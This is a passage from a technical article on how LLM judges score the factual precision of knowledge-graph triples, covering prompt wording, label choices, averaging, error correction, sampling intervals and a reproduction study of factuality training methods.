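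Giving the judge a reference answer along with the source can also make it less accurate. In a test on news summaries, balanced accuracy fell from 76.9% with the article alone to 61.8% when the judge also had a correct reference summary. The judge apparently rejected accurate sentences because the reference summary had left them out. A reference did help in a test where each question had a single correct answer. A judge of triples could likewise reject correct triples if it received a list of known triples alongside the passage, since the list would rarely be complete.

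Judges can also trust supplied information too much. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked judges whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. Given summaries of both standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. It caught only one when the prompt also contained a line from an incomplete register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5's catches fell from 23 to nine. When the prompt presented the same line as an unverified note, both models recovered most of the lost catches. A judge's reliance on a text therefore depends partly on how much authority the prompt gives that text.

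### The effect on a precision score

For triples, these errors would go in two directions. The judge might pass a familiar triple such as (NAFLD, associated_with, obesity) under a strict check even if the passage never mentions obesity. It can also fail a supported triple because the fact is unfamiliar or surprising, for example if a new trial has overturned a long-standing treatment. Deliberately false sources, which researchers use for testing, are an extreme case. Judging by the FreshQA results, facts that change often may cause less trouble than facts that were stable for decades and then changed.

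If the judge makes no other errors, the measured score is:

measured precision = S + a × U − r × D

S is the share of triples that the source supports. U is the share of triples that the source doesn't support but that agree with the judge's background knowledge, and a is the proportion of these that the judge accepts. D is the share of triples that the source supports but that conflict with the judge's background knowledge, and r is the proportion of these that the judge rejects.

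Suppose that a is 25% and r is 40%. These rates and the three graphs below are invented. Each graph has 100 triples, and the source supports 60 of them.

| Graph | Unsupported but familiar (U) | Supported but disbelieved (D) | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook facts | 30 | 0 | 67.5% |
| Mixed | 16 | 10 | 60.0% |
| New findings | 4 | 15 | 55.0% |

The textbook graph scores 12.5 points higher than the graph of new findings, although their sources support them equally well. The mixed graph gets the right score only because the judge's eight wrong verdicts cancel out. Someone who used those verdicts to clean the graph would keep four familiar but unsupported triples and delete four supported ones that may be its most informative entries.

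### An audit with altered sources

An evaluator can estimate both kinds of error by changing the source and checking whether the verdict changes too. No published audit seems to have done this in full for triples, but the experiments above include each part of the method.

1. **Choose the triples.** People select triples that their passages clearly support, including both famous and obscure facts. The judge first labels each one true, false or unknown without a passage, which gives a rough record of its background knowledge.
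2. **Create a rival.** An editor replaces the tail with a plausible alternative of the same type. An absurd or malformed alternative would give the judge other reasons to reject it.
3. **Alter the passage.** One version loses every sentence that supports the triple. A second is an unrelated passage from the same field. A third states the rival fact wherever the original fact appeared.
4. **Judge every combination.** The prompt and settings stay the same as in the real evaluation.

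For the naringenin passage, the rival to (naringenin, isa, flavonoid) could be (naringenin, isa, alkaloid), which names another class of plant compounds. The table shows the verdicts a reliable judge would give under the context-only standard.

| Passage | Original triple | Rival triple |
|---|---|---|
| Original | accept | reject |
| Support removed | reject | reject |
| Unrelated | reject | reject |
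| Rewritten for the rival | reject | accept |

How often the judge accepts the original triple in the second and third rows estimates a, at least for facts that it had labelled true. How often it rejects the rival triple in the last row estimates r. Under the general-truth standard, the verdict on the original triple would change to "accept" in the second and third rows. In the last row it would still be "reject", even though the triple is true, because the rewritten passage contradicts it by calling naringenin an alkaloid. The same audit can therefore test whether a judge applies the two standards differently.

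A person needs to check the edited passages, because support for a claim can remain in another sentence or in a paraphrase. Short passages are easier to check. Kumar and colleagues found that a judge given only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of its ability to find errors.

The judge should also give a reason for each rejection. In their test, Shah and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the judge named the right problem. Reasons are especially important for FActScore*, which also rejects trivial triples.

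Some verdicts will change even if the prompt doesn't. When Kochelka and colleagues repeated an identical run, 9% of Kimi K3's ratings and 11% of DeepSeek's changed, so an audit should include a repeat run with unaltered passages. The audit also needs a reasonable number of triples. If a judge accepts 20 of 200 triples that the passages no longer support, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 15%.

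A judge that fails the audit may need different training. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) points out that fact-checking models usually learn only from claims with complete evidence, so training never penalises them for keeping a verdict when the evidence is removed. It proposes training on pairs of examples with and without the supporting sentence. For the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, the model learns to accept the claim when the sentence is present and to abstain when it is missing, however well known the band is.

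## How the evaluator's prompt changes the verdict

A judge's verdict can change when the evaluator edits the prompt, even if the triple, the source and the model stay the same. Some verdicts should change if the new prompt sets a different standard, as GraphMERT's general-truth prompt does, but none should change if it only rewords the same standard.

These edits are not always easy to tell apart, because a prompt can lead a model to answer a different question from the one written in it. In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) gave ten open-weight models prompts of the form "I believe that X. Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes whether or not X is true. When X was false, the models got only 48.3% right, averaged over the phrasings "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain". Many of them had checked whether X was true instead of whether the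 speaker believed it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, 43% of the responses consisted mainly of fact-checking. When X was false, those responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest.

Adding an instruction not to fact-check raised accuracy on false statements from 48.3% to 80.7%, and adding an instruction to fact-check lowered it to 37.2%. The question and its right answer were the same each time. A judge asked whether a passage supports a claim could make a similar mistake by reporting whether the claim is true, although this test involved no passages. Lee and colleagues found that telling a judge to ignore its background knowledge solves only part of that problem.

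### "True or False?" or an open question

An evaluator can show the judge a claim and ask whether it is true, or ask an open question and compare the judge's answer with the claim. Min and colleagues tried both in 2023, using Inst-LLaMA as the judge and giving it retrieved passages each time. In the question-answering version, a model turned the claim into a question with an expected answer, answered the question without relying on the expected answer, and accepted the claim if the two answers matched.

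| Facts written by | True or False: F1 | Question answering: F1 |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 78.9% | 65.3% |
| ChatGPT | 71.4% | 58.2% |
| PerplexityAI | 69.2% | 47.3% |

These F1 scores evidently average the results for supported and unsupported facts. A judge that rejects every fact scores 35.7% here on InstructGPT's facts, exactly half of the 71.4% it scores when F1 covers only unsupported facts.

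The question-answering version did worse because many of the generated questions were vague. For the supported fact that Samuel Oboh is an architect, the question was "What is Samuel Oboh's job?" and the expected answer was "Architect". The judge answered "Vice President", which was also correct, but the method rejected the fact because the answers didn't match. Mistakes like this lowered the measured factual precision.

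Triples would often have the same problem, because many relations have several correct tails. A judge asked what naringenin is could answer "flavonoid", "antioxidant" or "a compound in citrus fruit". The method should work better for relations with only one correct tail, such as year of birth. It also keeps the judge from just agreeing with the proposed tail, because the judge hasn't seen it.

"True or False?" has a different weakness because it tests whether a claim is true, not whether the passage supports it. A judge that accepts a true but unsupported claim has arguably answered correctly. "Does the passage support this triple?" would make the context-only standard clearer.

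### What happens to undecided claims

The labels in the prompt determine how a judge can classify a claim that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Suppose a source supports 60 of 100 claims, contradicts 10 and doesn't settle the other 30. The table shows the score from a judge that classifies the 70 settled claims correctly.

| Labels offered | Treatment of the 30 undecided claims | Factual precision |
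|---|---|---|
| Supported, Not supported | all count as not supported | 60% |
| True, False | the judge has to guess, and accepts half | 75% |
| Supported, Contradicted, Undecided | all count as failures | 60% |
| Supported, Contradicted, Undecided | the evaluator leaves them out | 86% |

If the prompt offers the labels "Supported" and "Not supported", every claim has a correct label, but "Not supported" doesn't distinguish claims the source contradicts from claims it doesn't address. If the labels are "True" and "False", a claim the source doesn't settle has no correct label unless the prompt provides a rule for it. A third label for such claims solves both problems if the evaluator uses it.

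Some schemes also have a label for partial support. Min and colleagues decided against one because its definition can be subjective, so people may often disagree about when it applies. They split the text into atomic facts instead.

Judges don't always use an undecided label when they have one. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) tested this on AVeriTeC, a fact-checking dataset whose labels include Conflicting and Not Enough Evidence as well as Supported and Refuted. The judges received evidence collected by the dataset's annotators, so a failed search couldn't explain their mistakes. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. The dataset's label is Conflicting, but a panel of three models chose Refuted with an average confidence of 0.96.

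Without a Conflicting label, the panel chose Supported or Refuted for 88.7% of 150 claims with conflicting evidence. One of its members, Claude Haiku 4.5, did so for 84.0% when it judged alone. Both could have chosen Not Enough Evidence, but that label describes missing evidence rather than disagreement. Adding the Conflicting label reduced the panel's rate to 18.7%.

Xu also tested four newer judges one at a time. The main prompt included a description of when to use Conflicting, an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to Refuted, and three worked examples. A shorter prompt had the same four labels with only a brief explanation of each. The table shows how often each judge chose Supported or Refuted when the dataset's label was one of the other two.

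| Judge | Conflicting evidence, detailed prompt | Conflicting evidence, short prompt | Not enough evidence, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 63.3% | 8.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 64.4% | 20.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 59.3% | 20.0% |

The last column is less certain because it covers only 35 claims. The judge's errors raise a factual precision score only when it wrongly chooses Supported, but Xu's rates also count wrong Refuted verdicts.

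The short prompt doubled or tripled the rate for three of the four judges, partly because the two prompts set somewhat different standards. The detailed prompt defines Conflicting to include claims with a true core and a misleading framing, while the short prompt gives little more than the label's name. A middle version kept the definition and the instruction about mixed cases but left out the examples and the list of conditions. It made little difference to GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, but gpt-oss-120b's rate rose to 61.7% and Mistral Small 4's to 46.7%.

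The detailed prompt may also have made judges use Conflicting too often. Xu's account is inconsistent, with one passage reporting fewer false Conflicting labels under the short prompt and another reporting fewer under the detailed one. The first passage fits the published figures better, since they measure the change from the detailed prompt to the short one and are negative for all four judges. If that passage is correct, the detailed prompt's gains came with more false Conflicting labels, especially for Mistral Small 4.

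Two of the judges could identify many of the conflicts their verdicts had missed. In a separate conversation, Xu asked each judge whether the evidence included material on both sides, and required a quotation for each side. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 conflicting cases where it had chosen Supported or Refuted, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 28 of 45. Both rarely reported a conflict when the evidence was one-sided. The test failed Xu's validity checks for the other two judges.

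These results depend on the dataset's labels, which are uncertain. Xu had two people review 20 claims, and they gave the same label to only ten. They never both marked the same claim as conflicting. Some of the judges' supposed mistakes may therefore be reasonable readings of the evidence.

The label probabilities, which the original FActScore method compares, might still show the judge's uncertainty. But Xu's prompt asked for reasoning before the verdict, and by the time gpt-oss-120b reached the label, it gave its choice a probability of at least 0.99998 in all 279 responses. An evaluator who wants to use the probabilities to measure uncertainty would have to obtain them before the judge writes its reasoning.

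### What the judge has to break down

A prompt can tell the judge to list the parts of an answer and check each one, or to assess the answer as a whole. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, compared four prompts that gave the judge the same question, reference answer and candidate answer. The judge had to label the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported, with a separate prompt for each approach:

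- **Split the candidate:** list the candidate's claims and look for each one in the reference.
- **Holistic rubric:** assess correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without listing claims.
- **Split the reference:** list the reference's claims and check whether the candidate covers each one.
- **Split both:** make both lists.

Zhang took 200 questions from each of three datasets and used two candidate answers per question, one of which was an exact copy of the reference. In ASQA, a collection of ambiguous questions with several answers, the other candidate contained only the first half of the answers and had the label "partially supported". In TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, the other candidate was a wrong answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy.

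| Prompt | TruthfulQA | ASQA | ASQA, incomplete answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 97.75% | 56.5% | 16.0% |
| Holistic rubric | 96.75% | 72.0% | 46.5% |
| Split the reference | 97.25% | 93.25% | 87.0% |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.25% | 61.0% |

The ASQA labels depend on completeness, which may explain why splitting the candidate scored close to the 50% that answering "supported" every time would score. For example, one question asks when construction of the Sydney Harbour Bridge started. The reference gives 28 July 1923 for the bridge and 26 October 1928 for its arch, while the candidate gives only the 1923 date. When Claude Opus 4.6 split the candidate, it answered "supported", which counted as wrong. It answered "partially supported" with the holistic rubric and when it split the reference.

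For factual precision, "supported" is the right verdict because the candidate's only claim is in the reference. The missing date affects only recall. The 56.5% therefore mostly shows that GPT-4.1 didn't lower its verdict for omissions when the prompt had no instruction about them. It doesn't show that splitting the candidate is a bad way to check claims.

Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates, 20 from each dataset, and disagreed with the original labels on nine. All nine were incomplete ASQA answers that Zhang considered supported, such as one that gave the date when the states ratified the 13th Amendment but not the date when Congress passed it. Using Zhang's labels instead of the originals reversed the ranking of the three prompts tested. The table shows how many of GPT-4.1's 60 verdicts matched each set of labels.

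| Prompt | Original labels | Zhang's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate | 49 | 54 |
| Holistic rubric | 50 | 53 |
| Split the reference | 56 | 51 |

The order also reversed for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash Lite. The differences are small, and the new labels come from one person who may have seen the judges' verdicts. Still, the reason is clear. A prompt that makes the judge look for omissions does worse when omissions no longer count.

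Splitting the reference could cause a more serious problem for factual precision. With that prompt, the judge isn't told to check claims that appear only in the candidate, so it could miss an invented one. Tests on ASQA couldn't reveal this, because its incomplete answers contained nothing invented. In TruthfulQA, the wrong answers contradicted the reference, so a judge could find the error by splitting either the reference or the candidate.

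Asking the judge to consider completeness didn't have the same effect as changing its task. On 50 ASQA candidates, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 78% when it split the candidate, whether or not the prompt explicitly mentioned completeness. With three versions of the holistic rubric, it scored between 88% and 94%. The fields in a judge's reply may also affect its verdicts. When Zhang kept the holistic rubric but had GPT-4.1 fill in lists of supported and unsupported claims, its accuracy fell from 72% to 62%, a difference of only five candidates.

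The extractor has already split the candidate into triples, so a judge that checks them one at a time measures precision. The prompt can still ask the judge to break down the evidence. Xu had judges list the evidence for and against a claim before choosing a label. When the evidence conflicted, this reduced the rate of Supported and Refuted verdicts from 29.3% to 18.0% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 48.3% to 38.9% for gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 5 also improved, but Mistral Small 4 did not.

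GPT-5.6 Terra improved partly because it became more likely to label any claim Conflicting. It corrected 17 claims with conflicting evidence but mislabelled 11 more one-sided claims than before. gpt-oss-120b corrected 14 with no net increase in false alarms. An evaluator who adds a step like this should therefore check the claims that were easy before as well as the hard ones.

### The same question in different words

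In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) measured how often judges change their verdicts when only the wording of the prompt changes. They gave 25 judges 880 items, each in two wordings. The 250 factuality items are statements based on TruthfulQA, presented without a source, so the judges had to use their background knowledge. One wording was "Is this statement factually correct? Answer YES or NO only." Another was "Is the following statement accurate? Answer with one word: YES or NO."

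A judge may also give different verdicts when it receives the same prompt twice. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore repeated each prompt without changes and calculated:

cost of rewording = agreement between the two wordings − agreement between identical prompts

A negative result means rewording changed more verdicts than repetition did. The table shows some of the factuality results, with the difference in percentage points.

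| Judge | Agreement between wordings | Agreement between identical prompts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97.6% | 99.2% | −1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.8% | 90.8% | −2.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4% | 99.8% | −11.4 |
| Magistral Small | 80.4% | 94.4% | −14.0 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3 8B changed about the same share of their verdicts when the prompt's wording changed. But in repeat runs with the same prompt, DeepSeek changed nearly as many verdicts, while Llama changed hardly any. Without the repeat runs, the two models would look equally sensitive to wording.

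Random variation can hide the effect of wording, so a small difference doesn't prove that the effect is small. Suppose a judge accepts a claim with probability p under one wording and q under another. For yes-or-no verdicts, the formula in *JudgeSense* simplifies to an expected difference of −(p − q)², averaged over all claims.

If a judge accepts each claim with probability 0.9 under one wording of the prompt and 0.6 under the other, factual precision falls from 90% to 60%. But agreement between the two wordings is only 9 points (0.3² = 0.09) lower than the average agreement between identical prompts. If a judge has no random variation and accepts 90 of 100 claims under one wording and 60 of those 90 under the other, precision falls by the same amount, but agreement falls by 30 points. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues drew no conclusions from results where agreement between identical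 prompts was below 90%.

A judge can look less sensitive to wording because its verdicts have become less repeatable. This happened when Claude Haiku 4.5 was run through agent software, which sent items in batches of 50, instead of being called directly. Rewording the prompt lowered the factuality score by 1.0 points instead of 4.4, but agreement between wordings also fell, from 95.6% to 90.0%.

Among judges with repeatable results, rewording the prompt reduced the consistency of verdicts by an average of 5.7 points on factuality and 18.1 points on coherence, which judges rated from 1 to 5. When Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped the coherence ratings into high and low, the loss fell to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from having more labels. This is a reason to prefer a few clear labels for triples as well. Larger judges weren't reliably more stable. Qwen3 models with 8,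 14 and 32 billion parameters lost 6.0, 4.2 and 4.4 points on factuality.

The comparison assumes that both wordings mean the same thing. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of the benchmark partly because one of its factuality prompts reversed the meaning of the answers, so a judge that answered both prompts correctly appeared to contradict itself. They have since checked the labels and the direction of each question, but no independent reviewer has checked the 40 pairs of wordings. None of the 25 judges is an OpenAI model. The agreement figures don't measure accuracy, which Bellibatlu and colleagues report separately, so a judge that makes the same mistake under both wordings counts as perfectly stable.

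In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) gave two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, the harder task of choosing the better of two good answers, so many of the choices were close. Over 50 runs per question with the same prompt, an average of 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced this to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

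Yagubyan also rewrote the prompt and ran each version 20 times on each of ten questions. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Chance probably explains only a few of these changes, since with the original prompt a majority of 20 runs matched the majority of all 50 about 97% of the time. But the new prompt added step-by-step instructions as well as changing the wording. With so few cases, the true rate of changed verdicts could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. It would probably be lower for checking a triple against a clear passage.

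The company that hosts a model can also affect its verdicts. Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two hosting services with the same prompt and claims, and with randomness turned off. The verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims, or 78%. Anyone who changes the prompt and the hosting service at once can't tell which one changed the score.

### One triple, three prompts

The triple (NAFLD, associated_with, obesity) from the naringenin example shows which changes are acceptable. The triple is generally true, but the displayed passage doesn't mention obesity. The prompts below are illustrative.

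| Prompt | Standard | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Does the passage support this triple? Answer yes or no. | context-only | no |
| Is there support for this triple in the passage? Reply yes or no. | context-only | no |
| Answer yes if the passage supports this triple, or if it is generally true and the passage doesn't contradict it. Otherwise answer no. | general-truth | yes |

A judge should change its verdict only for the last prompt. If it answers "yes" to the reworded support question after answering "no" to the original, it has made a mistake, even though the triple is true.

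A judge that gives the same answer to all three prompts can still be wrong, though it would lose no points for sensitivity to wording. If it always answers "yes", it has probably used background knowledge where the prompt called only for the passage. If it always answers "no", it has either failed to apply the looser rule or lacks information about the link with obesity.

Running both versions of the support question several times helps show whether the wording caused a changed verdict. If the judge returns "yes" in one of ten runs with the original and nine of ten with the reworded version, the wording is the likely cause. If it returns "yes" about half the time with both, further rewording is unlikely to help, and the triple needs a human check or a better judge.

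## From verdicts to a comparable score

With the prompt and judge fixed, an evaluator still has to turn a list of verdicts into a number. Two evaluators with identical verdicts can rank models differently if they use different averaging methods.

### Averaging over triples or over responses

Suppose two models each describe a famous person and an obscure one. The table shows how many of their triples the source supports.

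| Model | Famous person | Obscure person | All triples pooled | Average of the two responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 | 2 of 10 | **76%** | 55% |
| B | 16 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 65% | **65%** |

Model A leads when every triple counts equally, because it writes most about the person it describes most accurately, but Model B leads when every response counts equally. Pooling the triples suits someone who will load them all into a database, because 76% is the share of entries with support. Averaging over responses suits someone who will look up one person at a time and is as likely to choose the obscure person as the well-known one.

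Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, published results that reverse in the same way. On 490 biographies, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 35.1% per response, and a version trained with the FLAME method averaged 33.8%. But the original model had 12.0 supported claims out of 27.6 in a typical response, or 43.5%, while the FLAME version had 10.6 out of 23.5, or 45.1%. Both gaps are small, and the per-response gap isn't statistically significant.

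How an evaluator samples triples also determines which average the score estimates. Giordano and Razniewski gave every entity equal weight, so BeQu estimates the average over entities. Sampling from the full list of triples would instead estimate the pooled share across all triples.

### Repeated triples, refusals and short answers

If 70 of 100 distinct triples are correct and the extractor outputs one of the correct ones 20 more times, the pooled score rises to 90 out of 120, or 75%. If it repeats an incorrect one instead, the score falls to 58%. Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates. In one biography that Amatya and colleagues scored with VeriScore, "a community leader" and "an community leader" received separate credit.

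Refusals can raise a score while the model gets fewer answers right. KnowRL, another training method in the same study, appeared to improve a model's accuracy on 500 short questions from 2.00% to 5.71%. But the metric counts only the questions the model answered. Refusals rose from 10% to 93% of the questions, and correct answers fell from nine to two.

When responses are very short, it matters how the score treats those that contain no claims. A method called FAITH taught the model to answer in a few words, so most of its responses to general factual requests contained no claims. Its precision on these requests was 10.1% when responses without claims scored zero and 78.1% when the average excluded them.

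A model can also avoid the question without refusing. When one model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it wrote that it had no information about him and then described what garden designers do. Nearly all of the claims in that description were supported, but none was about Suarez.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If people have measured how often a judge errs, simple algebra can correct the total. Let π be the true precision and p the share of triples that the judge accepts. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of correct triples that it accepts, and the false acceptance rate, f, is the share of incorrect ones. Accepted triples come from both groups:

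p = t × π + f × (1 − π) = f + (t − f) × π

Solving for π gives:

true precision = (p − f) ÷ (t − f)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The correction requires t to be greater than f, since a judge that accepts incorrect triples as often as correct ones provides no information.

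BeQu's control rates are 91.5% for Wikipedia triples and 2.2% for triples with swapped tails, so an observed precision of 60% becomes (0.600 − 0.022) ÷ (0.915 − 0.022), or about 64.7%.

The correction can go in either direction. A judge with BeQu's control rates gives too low a score whenever true precision is above about 21%, because it then rejects more correct triples than it accepts incorrect ones. Lee, Zeng and colleagues give the example of a more lenient judge that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones. Its score is too high when true precision is below 75% and too low when it is above, so it would overrate weak models and underrate strong ones.

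### Why the control rates may not fit

The corrected figure is reliable only to the extent that the control triples resemble the triples being scored. Giordano and Razniewski's lower rates for web triples would give very different corrections for the same observed 60%.

| Triples used to estimate t | Judge's acceptance rate | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 91.5% | 64.7% |
| Wikipedia and web | 64.1% | 93.4% |
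| Web only | 56.2% | 107.0% |

The web triples include errors and irrelevant material, so 56.2% is not a reliable estimate of t, as the impossible result of 107% confirms. But the Wikipedia triples are probably too easy, since their source is always among the saved texts, while a model answering from memory also produces facts that those texts leave out.

The 2.2% may be too low for a similar reason, since swapped tails are probably easier to reject than the mistakes models make. If the judge accepted 15% of those mistakes, the correction would lower the observed 60% to 58.8% instead of raising it.

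GPT-5 Nano's BeQu score is another reason for doubt. Its observed precision of 92.8% is higher than the 91.5% that the judge should give a perfect model, so the correction produces 101.5%. Chance may explain some of the excess. The judge is also likely to accept GPT-5 Nano's few basic facts more readily than an average fact from Wikipedia.

An evaluator must remeasure both rates for each standard, because which triples are correct depends on the standard. If a judge accepts (NAFLD, associated_with, obesity) when the passage doesn't mention obesity, the verdict is a false acceptance under the context-only standard and a true acceptance under the general-truth standard. BeQu's controls tested support from saved texts, so they can't provide rates for a judge that also accepts general truths.

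The judge's error rates can also differ between subject models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points. The judge's t − f was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value greatly magnifies any mismatch in the error rates.

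Lee, Zeng and colleagues proved that the correction still works when the labelled sample has a different true precision from the triples being scored, provided t and f stay the same. In Fiedler's biology test t and f changed, so the result doesn't contradict their proof.

### How many human labels

Error rates estimated from a small sample add their own uncertainty. If people label m₁ correct and m₀ incorrect triples to estimate t and f, and the judge scores n others, the approximate variance of the corrected precision is:

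[p(1 − p)/n + π²t(1 − t)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] ÷ (t − f)²

With 1,000 scored triples and BeQu's rates, the 95% interval around 64.7% is about ±3.4 points if the rates are known exactly. It widens to ±5.3 points if they are estimated from 100 correct and 100 incorrect triples. Using 200 human labels without a judge would give about ±6.6 points, so the judge adds a little precision here. A less accurate judge might add none. Lee, Zeng and colleagues tested seven judges on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. Using the human labels directly would have been more precise than correcting any judge's scores.

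Another method doesn't require estimating t and f. People label a random sample of the triples being scored, and the evaluator adjusts their result by the difference between the judge's score on all the triples and its score on the sample. If people find 66% of the sample correct, while the judge accepts 58% of the sample and 60% of the whole set, the estimate is 66 + (60 − 58) = 68%. A refinement called PPI++ reduces the adjustment when the judge is poor. In Fiedler's biology test it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

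The judge can also help choose which triples people check. Suppose it accepts 70% of a graph. People check 100 accepted triples and find 90 correct, then check 100 rejected ones and find 30 correct. The estimate is 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72%, with an interval of about ±4.9 points. Checking 200 triples drawn at random would give about ±6.2. A bad judge would widen the interval but not bias the estimate, because people supply every label.

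*LLMs as Stratification Signals for KG Accuracy Evaluation* (Marchesin, Ceccarello and Silvello, 2026) develops a version of this for whole entities. It has several models judge triples from memory, then groups entities by the share of their triples that the models accept. This reduced the cost of human checking by 11% to 54%. Accuracy estimates taken directly from the models were off by as much as 45%.

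### Sampling error

A precision score from a sample would vary if the evaluator drew another sample. For n independent triples, the usual 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 1,000 triples at 70%, this is about ±2.8 points. But triples from one source are rarely independent. A confusing passage can spoil many of them, and a clear one can make them all easy. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this similarity, from 0 when triples from the same source are no more alike than others to 1 when they all get the same verdict. With m triples per source, the variance grows by a factor that *GYROval* (2026) attributes to the survey statistician Kish:

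design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

With 20 triples per source and a within-source correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 4.8. The interval widens by the square root of 4.8, from ±2.8 to about ±6.2 points, so the 1,000 triples give only as much precision as about 208 independent ones. Taking two triples from each of 500 sources would narrow the interval to about ±3.1 points.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for calculating the extra variance from the data, so an evaluator doesn't have to guess the correlation. The calculation uses whether verdicts from the same source tend to fall on the same side of the average. *GYROval* gives about 50 sources as the usual minimum for such formulas, and the example of 1,000 triples with 20 per source has 50 sources.

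Checking several triples about one entity in a knowledge graph takes less time than checking the same number about different entities, because the annotator has already found the right pages. *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2019) proposes a framework that keeps annotation time low while still providing statistical guarantees. Its two-stage method draws entities with a probability proportional to their number of triples, and annotators then check up to a fixed number of triples for each. Because entities with more triples are more likely to be drawn, the average of the sampled entities' accuracies estimates the pooled precision of the whole graph.

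The usual interval fails when nearly everything is correct. Marchesin and Silvello (2024), in *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, give the example of a graph that is 90% accurate. An evaluator plans to stop as soon as the interval is within ±5 points, and the first 30 triples all happen to be correct. The formula then gives an interval of exactly 100% to 100%, so the evaluator stops with false certainty. They recommend the Wilson interval, which gives 88.7% to 100% for the same sample:

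[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

A year later, Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, argued instead for Bayesian intervals, which contain the true accuracy with a stated probability. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against the usual interval when there are fewer than a few hundred data points.

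To compare two models, the evaluator needs an interval for the difference between their scores. If each score has an independent error of ±2.8 points, the difference has an error of about ±4.0. Giving both models the same prompts usually reduces this error, because a hard prompt tends to lower both scores. The evaluator can then resample the prompts many times, keeping the two models' responses to each prompt together, and measure how much the difference varies.

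Repeated runs don't replace this calculation. GPT-5.4's precision in BeQu had a standard deviation of only 0.6 points over five runs, but every run used the same 500 entities, so the standard deviation is weak evidence of how much the score would change with different entities.

### Which gains survived

In a study published in October 2026, Amatya and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods for training models to be more factual, but could not fully reproduce any of them. The table shows one main result for each method, in percentage points.

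| Method and measure | Published gain | Reproduced gain |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, FActScore on biographies | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| FactAlign, F1@100 after retraining | 24.8 | −2.6 |
| FactGRPO, precision on biographies | 21.2 | 1.1 |
| KnowRL, accuracy on attempted questions | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| FAITH, precision on questions it should know | 1.2 | 0.3 |

FLAME's factual gain was reproduced at about half its original size, but its claim of no loss in helpfulness was not. FactAlign's released model beat its starting point by 2.7 points, so the failure was in the retraining, which left out part of the original data. KnowRL's higher score was reproduced, but the gain came from refusals rather than more accurate answers. The FactGRPO result is weak evidence against the method because the team had the resources for only about a tenth of the original training.

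They then trained all five methods on Llama 3.1 8B and scored them in the same way. On long answers, only two improvements over the untrained model were statistically significant, and both appeared only after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH improved precision on biographies that averaged 0.6 claims. FactGRPO gained 1.7 points in F1@K, VeriScore's combination of precision with a target number of claims, but this gain was no longer significant when the target rose from 20 claims to 23. Each method was trained once, on one small model, so larger models or longer training might still show a benefit.

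Changes to the measurement often mattered more than changes to the model.

| Change to the evaluation | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia article instead of web search as the source | the untrained model's precision on biographies fell from 35.1% to 14.0% |
| Removing claims irrelevant to the prompt | precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general requests, for methods with long answers |
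| Changing the target number of claims | F1@K moved by more than 10 points |
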